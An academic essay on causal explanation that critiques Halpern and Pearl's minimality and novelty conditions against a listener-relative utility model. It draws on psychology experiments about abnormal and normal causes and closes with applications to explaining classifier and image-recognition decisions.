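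However, probability may account for part of the result. Suppose each alien disease arises by itself in one alien in ten, and a disease always produces the ones it can cause. Two diseases then arise independently in about one alien in a hundred, while the disease that causes them both affects one in ten. In the chain, the two explanations are about equally likely. Probability alone therefore gives the same predictions as counting unexplained causes. Chu and Tenenbaum modelled Pacer and Lombrozo's main results and concluded that probability alone can explain one form of the preference for simplicity. Probability is unlikely to explain the whole preference, since Pacer and Lombrozo found that evidence favouring the more complex explanation weakened the preference but did not eliminate it.

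### When people prefer more

The preference for fewer causes also varies with the causal structure. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* describes a study in which 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. The preference for simplicity was strongest when the explanations gave one or two causes for two independent effects. It was modest when the choice was between one cause and two that together were enough to produce a single effect. With a third structure, participants preferred the complex explanation.

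Harding and colleagues cite work by Zemla and others (2017, 2023) as evidence that people often prefer explanations with more causal mechanisms. The 2023 paper reports that describing mechanisms increases people's preference for complex explanations. Harding and colleagues also cite Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's *Inside Ockham's Razor* (2024), but that paper investigates the mechanism behind the preference for simpler explanations, so it supports their claim less clearly.

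A preference for mechanisms conflicts with minimality more directly than a preference for several independent causes does. Suppose metabolic syndrome caused a man's heart disease, which caused his heart attack. If heart disease is a cause of the attack in every situation where he has it, then "he had heart disease" satisfies the causal condition by itself, and EX3 rules out an answer that adds the metabolic syndrome. But the longer answer explains how the attack came about and suggests another way to prevent one.

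People have reason to prefer simple explanations in some ways and complex ones in others. Every added cause makes an explanation less likely to be true, but can also make the outcome more likely if the explanation is true. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, likewise treat the two preferences as opposing rules of thumb.

These findings are only indirect evidence about the milk theft. The participants who diagnosed Treda did not know which diseases the alien had, so choosing an explanation also meant choosing what to believe. Alice already knows that both roommates drank the milk and only has to decide what to tell Bob. A more direct test would give participants all the facts about the theft and ask them to choose Alice's answer. Half could learn that Bob wants to confront the culprits, and the other half that he only wants to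 rule out a leak in the carton. Harding and colleagues' account predicts that people will name both roommates more often in the first case, whereas EX3 gives them no reason to name both in either case.

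## Must an explanation tell the listener something new?

The usual advice is to limit how much an explanation contains (minimality) and to tell the listener something new (novelty). Halpern and Pearl make novelty a condition because someone who asks why an event happened wants an answer that goes beyond what he already knows and lets him see that the fact cited would, if true, be a cause. The role of an explanation is to supply the information he needs to establish causation.

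Gärdenfors's view of why people ask for explanations supports this. As Chajewska and Halpern report it, a request expresses a "cognitive dissonance" between a fact the asker knows and the rest of their beliefs. If one of those beliefs had resolved the dissonance, they would not have needed to ask.

Ordinary speech seems to conflict with the novelty condition. People discover a fact and say "Aha! That explains it", although by then they know the fact. Halpern and Pearl reply that the fact explains the event relative to what the person knew before the discovery. The same reply covers an examiner who asks why iron rusts. She already knows the student's answer, but it is an explanation relative to someone who doesn't. The reply fails for a person who has known a fact for years and has only just found out what it led to, because he already knew the fact before that discovery.

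Halpern and Pearl also point out that the novelty condition leaves some events without any explanation. They think this fits the way we talk, since we do speak of "inexplicable events". But under their definition, an event can lack an explanation for two very different reasons. The owner of the television with no picture may have no complete explanation because some of the possible causes are hidden from him. Someone who knows about the April rain and the storms in May and June has no explanation of the June forest fire because, as Halpern and Pearl say, he already knows why it happened. Only the blank screen is inexplicable in the usual sense, since the person who knows about the rain and the storms could explain the fire to anyone who asked.

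The condition also relies on an idealised notion of knowledge, on which a person knows whatever is true in every situation he considers possible. In *Mathematical Explanations*, Halpern points out that everyone would then know all of mathematics, since mathematical truths hold in every causal model. Suppose someone asks why 4373 is the sum of two squares. A good answer is that it is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, because a theorem of Fermat's says that every such prime is the sum of two squares. On the idealised notion, the asker already knew this. Halpern solves the problem by letting the asker's epistemic state include impossible models, such as one in which 4373 is not prime. This represents his ignorance correctly, but the modeller now has to decide which truths the asker has failed to work out.

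### Three things that can be news

People can learn different things from the explanation that Mr Johansson got lung cancer "because he worked with asbestos". Someone who already knows that asbestos causes cancer may learn what his job was, while someone who knows his job may learn that it contributed to his illness. Someone who knows both facts but wonders whether smoking also played a part may infer that it did not.

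So a listener can learn from an explanation that the cause occurred, that it is connected to the effect, or that nothing else contributed. EX4, the novelty condition, tests only whether the listener already knew that the cause occurred, even in the general definition, where an explanation pairs a fact with a causal statement ψ.

### Mr Johansson's job

Halpern and Pearl say that the link between asbestos and cancer can explain Mr Johansson's illness to an acquaintance who already knows he worked with asbestos. But their general definition rejects the obvious pair, "asbestos causes cancer, and he worked with asbestos", because the acquaintance already knows the second part. Choosing a different ψ would not change this, since EX4 does not depend on ψ.

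Other pairs might still pass. Let J be 1 if Mr Johansson worked with asbestos, S be 1 if he smoked, and C be 1 if he has lung cancer. Suppose the acquaintance considers two equations possible:

- C = max(J, S): asbestos and smoking each cause cancer.
- C = S: only smoking does.

The listener knows that J and C are both 1, but not whether Mr Johansson smoked. That leaves three situations: asbestos is harmful and he didn't smoke, asbestos is harmful and he smoked, or asbestos is harmless and he smoked.

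"He smoked" satisfies all four conditions. It is a cause wherever it is true, and the acquaintance neither knows it nor can rule it out. "He worked with asbestos and did not smoke" also satisfies them. The acquaintance doesn't know whether this is true, because he doesn't know whether the man smoked. It can be true only if asbestos is harmful, in which case the job is a cause. Both halves are needed, because the job is not a cause if asbestos is harmless, and not smoking doesn't cause cancer.

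The definition therefore lets the acquaintance work out the link by elimination, but not hear it directly. Even that is possible only if Mr Johansson didn't smoke. If he did, "he smoked" is the only true explanation left, and it leaves out the asbestos, which was also a cause. This can't be what Halpern and Pearl intended. Requiring only that the pair as a whole be new solves the problem, because the link and the job together then count as an explanation whether or not he smoked.

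The 2016 revision does not solve this problem by itself, even though it made novelty optional. Under the revised definition, as Halpern states it in *Mathematical Explanations*, an explanation consists only of facts, with no causal statement attached. "He worked with asbestos" then fails, regardless of novelty, because the job is not part of any cause in the situation where asbestos is harmless. "He worked with asbestos and did not smoke" now fails as well, because the revision requires the explanans to produce the cancer in every situation the acquaintance considers possible, and it would not do so if asbestos were harmless.

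If we put the causal statement back and apply the revised conditions only to models in which it is true, the causal link and the job together satisfy those conditions. But the optional novelty condition, unrevised, would classify this explanation as trivial because the acquaintance already knew about the job. It would give the same label to an explanation that taught him asbestos causes cancer as to one that told him nothing.

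A modeller can avoid the difficulty under either definition by turning the link into a variable. Let H be 1 if asbestos is harmful, so that

C = max(min(J, H), S).

"Asbestos is harmful" is now a fact like any other. The acquaintance doesn't know it, it is a cause or part of one wherever it is true, and it counts as an explanation by itself. This matches what Halpern and Pearl say about the case. But the model then treats a general truth about asbestos as something an intervention could make false, and the modeller must know in advance which connections the asker is unsure about.

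Halpern (2024) and Halpern and Pass (2025) repeat the example to illustrate that an asker will not accept the job as an explanation if he already knew about it. That is true if he also knows what asbestos does. If he doesn't, the explanation has to mention the job, because otherwise he has only a general fact about asbestos and must connect it to Mr Johansson on his own.

### The late meeting

Harding and colleagues argue against the novelty condition with a case where the listener already knows both the fact and its connection to the effect. Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and finds Charlie cross with him. Bob knows his lateness is a cause, because Charlie is famously punctual. But he also forgot Charlie's birthday the week before, and he wonders whether Charlie would have been cross about the lateness alone. When Charlie leaves the room, Bob asks Alice why Charlie is cross.

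Bob thinks it equally likely that the lateness was enough and that it took both offences. He is going to apologise for being late, and has to decide whether to apologise for the birthday as well. If Charlie isn't thinking about the birthday, he would rather not bring it up. Harding and colleagues give him these rewards:

| Bob apologises for | The lateness was enough | It took both |
|---|---|---|
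| The lateness only | 1 | −1 |
| The lateness and the birthday | −1 | 1 |

In fact the lateness was enough, and Alice says "because you were late". Her explanation is true in both situations, so a literal listener learns nothing from it. He still thinks the two situations are equally likely, so each apology has an expected reward of 0.

A pragmatic listener considers what else Alice could have said. "Because you forgot Charlie's birthday" is true only if both offences were necessary, and in that case it would have led even a literal Bob to the right apology. Since Alice wants to help, she would have said it if it were true. Bob concludes that the birthday did not matter and apologises only for being late, which earns him 1. Without an answer he would have averaged 0, so the answer gains him 1.

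Harding and colleagues call the example contrived because they assume that Alice has time to name only one cause before Charlie returns. They do not need this assumption. Suppose she could also say "because you were late and forgot the birthday". If it took both offences, she would mention the birthday, either alone or with the lateness, unless that was too much trouble. So if she mentioned only the lateness, Bob could still infer that the birthday was irrelevant.

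The inference depends on what Bob believes about Alice. If he suspects that she doesn't know about the birthday, or thinks she would find it too awkward to mention, he can't infer anything from her not mentioning it. With the paper's payoffs, it is too awkward to mention if the awkwardness subtracts more than 1 from her payoff, since naming the birthday improves a literal Bob's average reward by 1. She would then blame the lateness in either situation, and Bob's gain would be 0.

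Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, neither "because you were late" nor "because you forgot Charlie's birthday" is an explanation for Bob, because he already knows both facts. Yet if both offences had been needed, the birthday answer would have told him exactly what he wanted to know. It fails for the same reason as the answer about Mr Johansson's job, and the same repair would work for it.

### Does unstated news count?

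The best defence of the novelty condition is that "because you were late" does give Bob new information, although Alice leaves it unstated. She implies that forgetting the birthday made no difference, which is a claim about the causal model. Under the general definition, she has given him a pair made up of the fact "you were late" and the causal statement "the birthday did not matter". Bob didn't know the causal statement, so he didn't know the pair. On this view, the example shows only that EX4 is wrong to require the fact itself to be new, not that an explanation can lack new information altogether.

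It would be a mistake to stop there, because the repair that admits the asbestos link does not admit this pair.

The lateness is a cause of Charlie's crossness in both of the situations Bob considers possible, so it satisfies the causal condition without any statement about the birthday. EX3, the minimality condition, therefore removes that statement. EX3 kept the statement about asbestos because the acquaintance needed it to see that the job was a cause. Halpern and Pearl designed their conditions to establish that the fact cited is a cause, and learning that nothing else was a cause does not help establish that. A defender who wants to count that information as part of the explanation has to relax minimality as well as novelty.

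If the defender does so, much of the dispute disappears, because Harding and colleagues' formula implies a broad novelty requirement. If an answer leaves the pragmatic listener's probabilities exactly as they were, he chooses as he would have without it, so the two halves of the formula are equal and his gain is 0. An answer can therefore help him only by changing what he believes. Changing his beliefs isn't enough, though, because news that doesn't change his decision also has a gain of 0, as when Bob learned that both of his roommates had drunk the milk.

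The remaining difference is partly that Halpern and Pearl look for new information in the fact cited, while Harding and colleagues look for it in everything the listener infers. Harding and colleagues have the advantage here, because the inference about the birthday depends on what Alice knows and what else she could have said, and Halpern and Pearl's definition doesn't include a speaker.

The two sides also disagree about what to call an answer that tells the listener nothing new. Under the 2005 definition, it is not an explanation for that listener, whereas Harding and colleagues call it an explanation with no value to him. Their description seems better. If Bob had already worked out that only the lateness mattered, "because you were late" would still answer his question correctly, though it wouldn't be useful to him. Halpern comes close to conceding this when he later calls such answers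 "trivial".

Neither theory can account for reminders, because both assume that a listener has everything he knows in mind at once. A man who can't think why his car won't start may already know that he left the lights on overnight. Reminding him of this answers his question without giving him a new fact.

### Why unknown causes usually make better answers

If novelty is not a condition, a listener-relative account still has to explain why people usually prefer to hear causes they don't know about. Harding and colleagues return to the example of the burning house, where the fire required both the thatch and the drought. Alice now thinks that Bob may be deciding whether to replace his thatched roof or whether to move to an area without droughts. Moving has a reward of 0, while staying has a reward of 1 if only the roof matters and −1 otherwise.

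If Bob knows nothing about what causes fires, and Alice thinks the two decisions are equally likely, she has no reason to prefer one cause to the other. The thatch is as useful for the decision about the roof as the drought is for the decision about moving.

Now suppose Bob already knows that the drought was a cause. Three equations remain: only the drought matters, the drought and the thatch are both necessary, or either is enough. "Because of the drought" rules out none of them, so a literal listener gains nothing from it whichever decision he faces. "Because of the thatch" rules out the first. If Bob is deciding about his roof and sometimes makes mistakes (β = 1, as before), hearing this raises the probability that he replaces the roof from 0.58 to 0.73. It doesn't affect his decision about moving. Alice should therefore cite the thatch, the cause Bob doesn't know about, and this follows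 without a rule about novelty.

Citing a cause the listener already knows can harm a pragmatic listener. Suppose Bob expects Alice to choose the more helpful of the two true answers. If she says "because of the drought", which he already knew, he concludes that the thatch did not matter. He then keeps his roof with probability 0.73, and his gain is −0.31. The same inference helped him at the late meeting, where the known cause was the only one, but it misleads him here because the thatch also contributed. A speaker therefore has a reason to mention any further cause she knows of that matters to the listener, and can safely repeat the known cause if she knows of no other.

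The preference for unknown causes disappears when they have no bearing on what the listener is doing. Suppose Bob knows that the thatch was a cause, doesn't know about the drought, and is deciding only whether to replace his roof. He should replace it under every equation he still considers possible, so in the listener model, telling him about the thatch and telling him about the drought both have a gain of 0. A novelty condition, even a repaired one, still favours telling him about the drought.

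Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, similarly treats novelty as one interest among several. People who ask about an event may want to know the most remarkable part of its causal history, the most remediable or blameworthy part, or "the least obvious of the discoverable parts". Bob wants to know the part he can remedy, because he has his own roof to think about.

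## Do people give and interpret explanations as the listener model predicts?

When Alice doesn't know why Bob is asking about the fire, Harding and colleagues have her answer as if he were playing the manipulation game, in which he picks one variable and scores by how often changing it would change the outcome. Suppose, as before, that 10% of houses have thatched roofs, but that there is now a drought 90% of the time. Bob's scores under his four equations are then:

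| Bob acts on | Only the roof matters | Only the drought matters | Both are necessary | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The roof | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The drought | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A literal Bob who hears "because of the thatch" rules out the equation under which only the drought matters. Under the other three, the expected score is (1 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 = 2/3 for acting on the roof and 1/3 for acting on the drought, so he acts on the roof. If he hears "because of the drought", he acts on the drought. Alice can therefore direct him to either variable by naming it, and she should name the one with the higher score.

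Psychologists call the rarer event abnormal and the more common one normal, and they use the same words for events that break or follow a rule. The model predicts that speakers will cite the abnormal cause when the outcome requires both causes, and the normal one when either is enough. The second prediction is more surprising because researchers had assumed for decades that people always prefer abnormal causes.

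### Which cause do speakers name?

In an 1870 American case, a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt then hid it where they knew the child could find it, and the child was injured. The court decided that the seller was not the cause because the relatives had been negligent. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) tested whether one person's misconduct makes people see someone else as less of a cause.

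In their third experiment, 240 people read that Suzy and Billy both entered an office at nine and a motion detector went off. In some versions, Billy had been told to stay away. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Suzy caused the detector to go off. When it took two people to trigger the detector, Suzy's average rating was 4.11 if Billy was allowed in and 2.46 if he was not, a large effect of about 0.9 standard deviations. When one person was enough, Billy's disobedience made almost no difference (4.62 and 4.53).

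Rarity had the same effect as rule-breaking. In a fourth experiment, with 107 people in the analysis, Alex flipped a coin and rolled two dice, and participants rated the statement "Alex won because of the coin flip". If he needed both heads and a high enough roll, the average rating was 5.19 when a high enough roll was likely and 2.88 when it was unlikely, a difference of 1.7 standard deviations. If either was enough, the ratings were 4.27 and 4.46, which did not differ reliably.

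Kominsky and colleagues found the effect even for a good outcome. When Suzy and Billy accidentally deleted emails containing viruses, Suzy's rating fell from 4.27 to 2.90 if Billy was breaking a rule. There was no blame for this outcome, so participants could not have been lowering her rating just to excuse her as the innocent party.

These experiments support the first half of the prediction but do not test the second half directly, because participants did not have to choose between two causes. Gerstenberg and Icard gave participants such a choice in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments* (2020). Participants watched clips in which balls A and B each had to get past a blocker to reach ball E. One blocker let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. After ten clips, participants saw both balls get through and ball E roll through a gate, and chose whether this happened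 because of A or because of B. They tended to choose the unlikely ball when E needed both hits and the likely ball when one hit was enough. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe had already found in 2017 that people prefer the normal cause when one cause is enough.

In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg repeated the choice with the balls and with an animated version of the motion detector. In their first experiment, which kept 154 of 210 recruits after comprehension checks, 89% chose the abnormal cause when both causes were necessary and 32% when either was enough. In the second, which kept 143 of 213, the figures were 87% and 33%. So the structure changed most people's answers, whether the abnormal event was rare or forbidden.

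The averages do not show how much participants differed, however. In the second experiment everyone made both choices, and only 80 of the 143 participants followed the predicted pattern. Another 44 chose the abnormal cause both times, 16 chose the normal cause both times, and 3 did the reverse of what the model predicts.

All of these results were also available before Harding and colleagues published their model, and two of its three authors, Gerstenberg and Icard, had worked on many of the experiments. The model fits a pattern its authors already knew, which supports it less than correctly predicting new results would.

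### Causal strength without a listener

In all of these experiments, participants rated a sentence or chose between two, with no listener who would use their answer. A theory of how strong each cause seems could therefore explain the choices without an account of communication.

In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe propose that a cause seems strong to the extent that it was necessary and sufficient for the outcome, with weights that depend on how normal it was. The idea is that an abnormal event makes people imagine its absence. In a simple version, the strength of a cause C is

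(1 − P(C)) · N + P(C) · S.

P(C) is the probability of C. N is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without C and 0 otherwise. S is the probability that C would still produce the outcome if the other cause could vary.

If the fire needed both thatch and drought, the strength of the thatch is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the strength of the drought is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If either was enough on its own, neither was necessary, so the strength of the thatch is 0.1 and the strength of the drought is 0.9. The theory makes the same prediction as the manipulation game without including a listener.

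The overlap is even closer with Quillien and Lucas's theory in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection* (2023). Harding and colleagues point out that the game's reward becomes Quillien and Lucas's measure of causal strength if one replaces the plain probabilities with a sampling procedure that accounts for what actually happened. Harding and colleagues regard the two approaches as compatible, and suggest that people judging causal strength imagine a listener playing the game. That may be so, but people's choices would look the same if they didn't imagine a listener.

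Alex's coin flip does separate the game from the simple strength formula. The easy roll was anything above 2, which has a probability of 35/36, and the hard roll was anything above 11, which has a probability of 1/36. The coin's value in each case is as follows:

| What Alex needed | Dice roll | Score in the manipulation game | Simple strength formula | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
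| Both | Easy | 0.97 | 0.99 | 5.19 |
| Both | Hard | 0.03 | 0.51 | 2.88 |
| Either | Easy | 0.03 | 0.50 | 4.27 |
| Either | Hard | 0.97 | 0.50 | 4.46 |

When either the coin or the roll was enough for Alex to win, the game gives the coin a far higher score if the roll was hard, since the coin then usually decided whether Alex won. The strength formula gives the coin the same score whether the roll was hard or easy, and so did the participants. With about fifty people in these two conditions, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but probably not one as large as the difference in the game's scores. The result counts against treating the game's reward as a measure of how causal an event seems. It counts less against Harding and colleagues' model, which predicts which cause a speaker will name, not how people will rate one cause by itself.

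A theory of strength also accommodates rule-breaking more easily than the game does. The game weights each possible situation by its probability, and a forbidden act need not be improbable. Kominsky and colleagues hold that people naturally imagine what would have happened if someone had obeyed a rule, just as they naturally imagine the usual event in place of a rare one. To get the same result from the game, one would have to assume that people treat forbidden acts as unlikely, or replace the probabilities with a broader measure of normality.

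People prefer the abnormal cause when both causes are necessary (89%) more strongly than they prefer the normal cause when either is enough (68%). Neither theory explains this difference. In the game, naming the better cause has the same advantage in both structures, whatever the listener's prior beliefs. In the strength formula, the gap between thatch and drought is 0.8 in both structures.

Kirfel and colleagues suggest that speakers also want to report unusual events, because a listener can assume the usual ones happened. This gives speakers a second reason to name the abnormal cause when both causes are necessary, and a reason not to name the normal one when either is enough. Gärdenfors's idea that an explanation should make the outcome less surprising, which Chandra and others developed further in 2024, has a similar effect. If both causes are necessary, the probability of a fire is 0.9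 given thatch and 0.1 given drought. If either is enough, the probability is 1 given either, so both answers reduce surprise equally. A speaker who cared about both surprise and control would show roughly the uneven pattern that Kirfel and colleagues found.

### What do listeners infer?

Your friend Suzy needs to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school, and you know she is good at one and bad at the other. She says she got in because she passed anatomy. Most people would guess that anatomy was her weak subject. A theory of causal strength alone does not predict this guess, because it describes how people judge causes, not what listeners learn from those judgements.

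Kirfel and colleagues tested such guesses by telling participants about Ben, a fictional earlier participant. Ben had seen both balls get through, or both employees enter the office, and had chosen one of the two explanations. In the first experiment, participants knew whether both events were necessary but not which was abnormal. They used a slider to show which of two scenes they thought Ben had seen. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that the event he named was abnormal, the average was 85 when both were necessary and 41 when either was enough.

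In the second experiment, participants knew which event was abnormal and had to guess whether both events were necessary or either was enough. They leaned towards both being necessary when Ben named the abnormal event (74 out of 100), and towards either being enough when he named the normal one (27 out of 100).

Kirfel and colleagues compare these figures with Bayes' rule. In the second experiment, 87% of participants had named the abnormal cause when both were necessary and 33% when either was enough. If the two structures are equally likely to begin with, then after the abnormal cause is named the probability that both were necessary is

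0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725,

which is close to 74 out of 100. They give 0.275 as the corresponding figure for the normal cause, also close to what participants said. But this second figure is a mistake. Only 13% named the normal cause when both were necessary, against 67% when either was enough, so the rule gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67) = 0.16. Participants drew the right conclusion from a normal cause but were less sure of it than they could have been.

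The same mistake affects an argument about individuals. The 80 people who had followed the predicted pattern adjusted their guesses most, with a gap of 59 points between the two answers. The 44 who always named the abnormal cause had a gap of 31. Kirfel and colleagues say that Bayes' rule predicts a smaller gap for the second group, and illustrate this with assumed probabilities for each group. Applying the rule correctly to those probabilities gives both groups a gap of about 50 points. Someone who nearly always names the abnormal cause should take the mention of a normal one as strong evidence, but these participants apparently didn't.

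The main finding still holds after these corrections. People can use an explanation to infer facts that the speaker did not state, and their inferences go in the direction that speakers' choices would justify.

### Does the speaker have the listener in mind?

Harding and colleagues present these inferences as a success for their pragmatic listener. But their derivation relies on possibilities that the participants had ruled out. In the fire example, Bob thinks that only the roof might matter, or only the drought, so each answer rules something out, and a literal listener would act differently on each. Kirfel and colleagues' participants knew that either both events were necessary or each was enough on its own. "Because ball A went through" is true in both cases, at least on a definition of cause that handles overdetermination. A literal listener would learn nothing from it, or from the same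 sentence about ball B. A speaker planning for that listener would therefore have no reason to prefer either ball, and a pragmatic listener could infer nothing from her choice.

The listener model can still account for this result if Ben chose his answer for an imagined listener who knew less, and the participants realised this. But Kirfel and colleagues' account is simpler. It requires only that Ben use "because" in the usual way and that the participants ask themselves what they would have said in his place. Ben was a participant choosing an answer in an experiment, so he need not have been thinking about a listener.

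The inference experiments show that listeners reason about speakers. In the theory, an explanation's quality depends on its audience because speakers also reason about listeners, and the experiments do not show that they do. Kirfel and colleagues also point out that listeners could make all the same inferences if everyone's preferences were reversed, with people naming normal causes when both causes are necessary and abnormal ones when either is enough. The usefulness of a shared preference therefore cannot explain why people have this particular one.

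One reason for the direction, based on the manipulation game, is that the named cause is the better one to act on. This applies even when the listener can't tell how the causes combine. Suppose he also doesn't know which ball was unlikely, and he hears that E went through the gate because of A. Either both hits were necessary and A was unlikely, or one was enough and A was likely. A is the ball to act on in both cases, so the explanation is useful to him even though he doesn't know which case is real.

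It is less clear what a fully informed listener gains from an explanation, since he could work out for himself which ball to act on. Kirfel and colleagues reply that real listeners are seldom fully informed, and that a speaker can save them the effort of working it out. But in the current model, a listener who knows everything makes the same choice after either answer, so the speaker should have no preference between the two. A theory of causal strength instead predicts that the speaker will name the same cause however much the listener knows.

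Changing the listener's aims should separate the theories even more clearly. Suppose that thatch is rare, drought is common, and either is enough to start a fire. The listener model predicts that a speaker who doesn't know what the listener wants will name the drought, but that she will name the thatch if she knows he is deciding whether to replace a thatched roof. A theory of causal strength doesn't take his aims into account, so it predicts the drought both times. *Do as I explain*, a 2024 conference paper by Kirfel, Harding and others, links explanation to action by arguing that explanations communicate optimal interventions. Results that depend on what the listener wants or can do would favour the listener model, since a general preference for abnormal or normal causes cannot produce them.

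### From what people prefer to what is good

Harding and colleagues treat people's judgements about particular explanations as data that a definition of explanatory goodness should account for. They also count the experiments on normality as evidence against Halpern and Pearl's novelty condition, because participants cited events that everyone involved already knew about.

The experiments are weak evidence against the novelty condition. Participants had to choose one of two sentences and could not answer that neither was an explanation. Halpern and Pearl could also say, as they do about the examiner and the rusting iron, that each sentence explains the outcome relative to someone who hadn't seen it. The late meeting is a better counterexample because it shows what Bob gains from hearing a cause he already knows.

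More generally, it is hard to infer how good an explanation is from how many people prefer it. When either cause was enough, about a third of Kirfel and colleagues' participants still named the abnormal one. This was the worse answer by the standard of the manipulation game, because a listener who acted on it would seldom change the outcome. It would have been no more helpful to the listener if nine tenths had named it. Anyone who thinks an explanation is good because it helps the listener must therefore be willing to say that most people sometimes prefer a bad one.

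People may also prefer an explanation for reasons other than its quality. Some psychologists think that a wish to blame wrongdoers distorts judgements about causes. This probably doesn't explain people's judgements about the billiard balls, but it could explain part of what they say about Billy. If a court relied on such judgements, agreement among jurors would not make their explanation of an injury any better.

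Judgements about examples still matter, because if a theory implies that almost every ordinary explanation is bad, it is probably wrong about what explanations are for. But if an explanation's quality is the listener's gain, an experiment can measure it directly. Researchers could give listeners either the explanation that most speakers prefer or the one that most reject, let them choose which ball to act on, and count how often the listeners change the outcome.

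## How well do the Halpern-Pearl criteria explain a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "refuse" to a loan application or "ladybug" to a photograph. Halpern and Pearl's approach fits a classifier better than a forest fire in one respect, because nobody has to guess the equations. The features of the input are the possible causes, the label is the effect, and the program is the equation that connects them. One intervenes by changing a feature and running the program again.

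Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan if and only if the applicant's income is low and her debt is high. Let L be 1 if her income is low, H be 1 if her debt is high, and R be 1 if the model refuses the loan:

R = min(L, H).

This has the same form as the forest fire example in which the fire needed both matches. The exogenous variables determine the applicant's figures, so each of the four contexts describes one kind of applicant.

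A bank employee who knows the rule asks why the model refused a particular applicant. Under the 2005 definition, nothing is left to explain, just as with the fire, because the model refuses only one kind of applicant. Under the revised definition, K can include all four kinds of applicant. Low income alone then fails as an explanation, because someone with a low income and little debt gets the loan, and high debt alone fails for a similar reason. Only the pair guarantees a refusal, so "her income was low and her debt was high" is the minimal sufficient explanation. It is trivial in Halpern's sense, since anyone who knows the rule can infer it from the refusal.

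The answer changes again if K contains only this applicant. Her debt is then high in every context, so low income is enough by itself:

| Definition | Contexts in K | "Her income was low" | "Her income was low and her debt was high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Refusals only | Fails EX4 | Fails EX3 and EX4 |
| Revised | All four kinds of applicant | Fails EX1(b) | Explanation (trivial) |
| Revised | This applicant only | Explanation (trivial) | Fails EX2 |

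The applicant herself knows her income and debt but not the model's rule. Read literally, the general 2005 definition gives her no explanation, just as it gave Bob none, because she already knows every fact the model uses.

The repair that worked for Mr Johansson's acquaintance would give her only part of the answer. Her low income is a cause of the refusal by itself, so "income can make a difference, and yours was low" satisfies the repaired conditions. Minimality then excludes her debt, which would need a separate explanation. To include both her income and her debt in one explanation, we need the sufficiency condition that Halpern added in 2016.

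### Choosing the possible inputs

Researchers who apply the theory to classifiers use the revised definition. Chockler and Halpern represent an image classifier with one variable for each pixel and one for the label, so each context is an image. In the 2005 definition, K represented what the asker did not know. Here the asker may already know every pixel of the image, and the analyst chooses K as the set of images over which the selected pixels must produce the label.

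Chockler and Halpern correct an earlier application of the definition. In 2021, Mothilal and colleagues used it to compare tools that score features by importance with tools that look for a small change that would alter the output. According to Chockler and Halpern, Mothilal and colleagues put every possible image into K and made the causal condition stricter, requiring the facts cited to include a complete actual cause. Halpern's definition requires only that at least one of those facts be part of an actual cause.

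Chockler and Halpern show the difference with an election in which three people can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough for her to win. "A voted for her" should explain the victory, and under Halpern's definition it does. But if A and C both voted for her, the actual cause is the pair of votes, just as it was the pair of matches. "A voted for her" leaves out C's vote, so it fails the stricter condition. K also contains the case where all three voted for her, so the only explanation that passes is "all three voted for her". Similarly, a cat's ears and nose might be enough for the label "cat", and so might its tail and hind paws. The stricter condition rejects each of these answers and accepts only a combination of all of them.

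Chockler and Halpern also prove that the causal condition is often unnecessary. Their proof assumes that the features do not affect one another, that every combination of them is possible, that the label depends on nothing else, and that some change to the features would alter it. Under these assumptions, any minimal set of features that guarantees the label also satisfies the causal condition. The smallest change that would alter the label must involve a feature in the set, since otherwise the set would still guarantee the old label. The features in that change are together a but-for cause, so the set contains part of a cause.

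The proof does not apply to partial explanations, where the label is only probable. Chockler and Halpern construct a counterexample, which we can apply to an image of eleven black or white pixels. The classifier outputs "yes" if an even number of the last ten pixels are black, except that when none of them is black, it outputs "yes" only if the first pixel is black. Suppose the number of black pixels among the last ten is even 90% of the time. If we make the first pixel black, the probability of "yes" is then 0.9. But the first pixel matters only when the other ten are all white, which is one of the 512 even arrangements and so rare if they are all equally likely. The example is contrived, as Chockler and Halpern admit, but it shows that a high probability of the label is not evidence that the feature affected it.

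### Finding the pixels that suffice

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define explanation for a single image. Each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel keeps its original colour and 0 if a fixed masking value, such as black, replaces it. A set of pixels explains the label if it meets two conditions:

- With only those pixels visible, the classifier still gives the original label.
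- No smaller part of the set has this effect.

The definition needs only one context, the completely masked image, so the explanation depends on the masking value. In the loan model, masking a figure would mean replacing it with a default. If the default applicant has a good income and little debt, both of the real applicant's figures are needed to produce a refusal. If the default applicant has a good income and high debt, the real applicant's low income is enough. If the model would refuse the default applicant, the explanation is the empty set, a result that Chockler and colleagues accept for images.

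They also prove that their definition matches Halpern's definition of actual cause, provided the blank (fully masked) image has a different label from the photograph. But if a set of pixels explains why the photograph is labeled "ladybug", the masking of those pixels is an actual cause of a different fact, that the blank image is not labeled "ladybug". Covering the same pixels in the photograph may not change its label, because other pixels may also be enough to produce it.

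Their program, ReX, searches for a small sufficient set without any access to the inside of the classifier. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Split the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on the 14 versions of the image that leave one, two or three rectangles visible, and record which versions keep the label.
3. Score each rectangle 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest combination that keeps the label and needs that rectangle. If two rectangles work only together, each scores 1/2.
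4. Take the smallest combination that kept the label, and split its rectangles into four in turn. While splitting one, leave any others in the combination visible.
5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same score.
6. Repeat the process from 20 random starting points, and average the scores to rank every pixel.
7. Start from a completely masked image and uncover pixels in order of rank until the label returns.

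For a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, most of the score was around the rear tyre. The rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus", while the front tyre also needed a small piece of the rear one.

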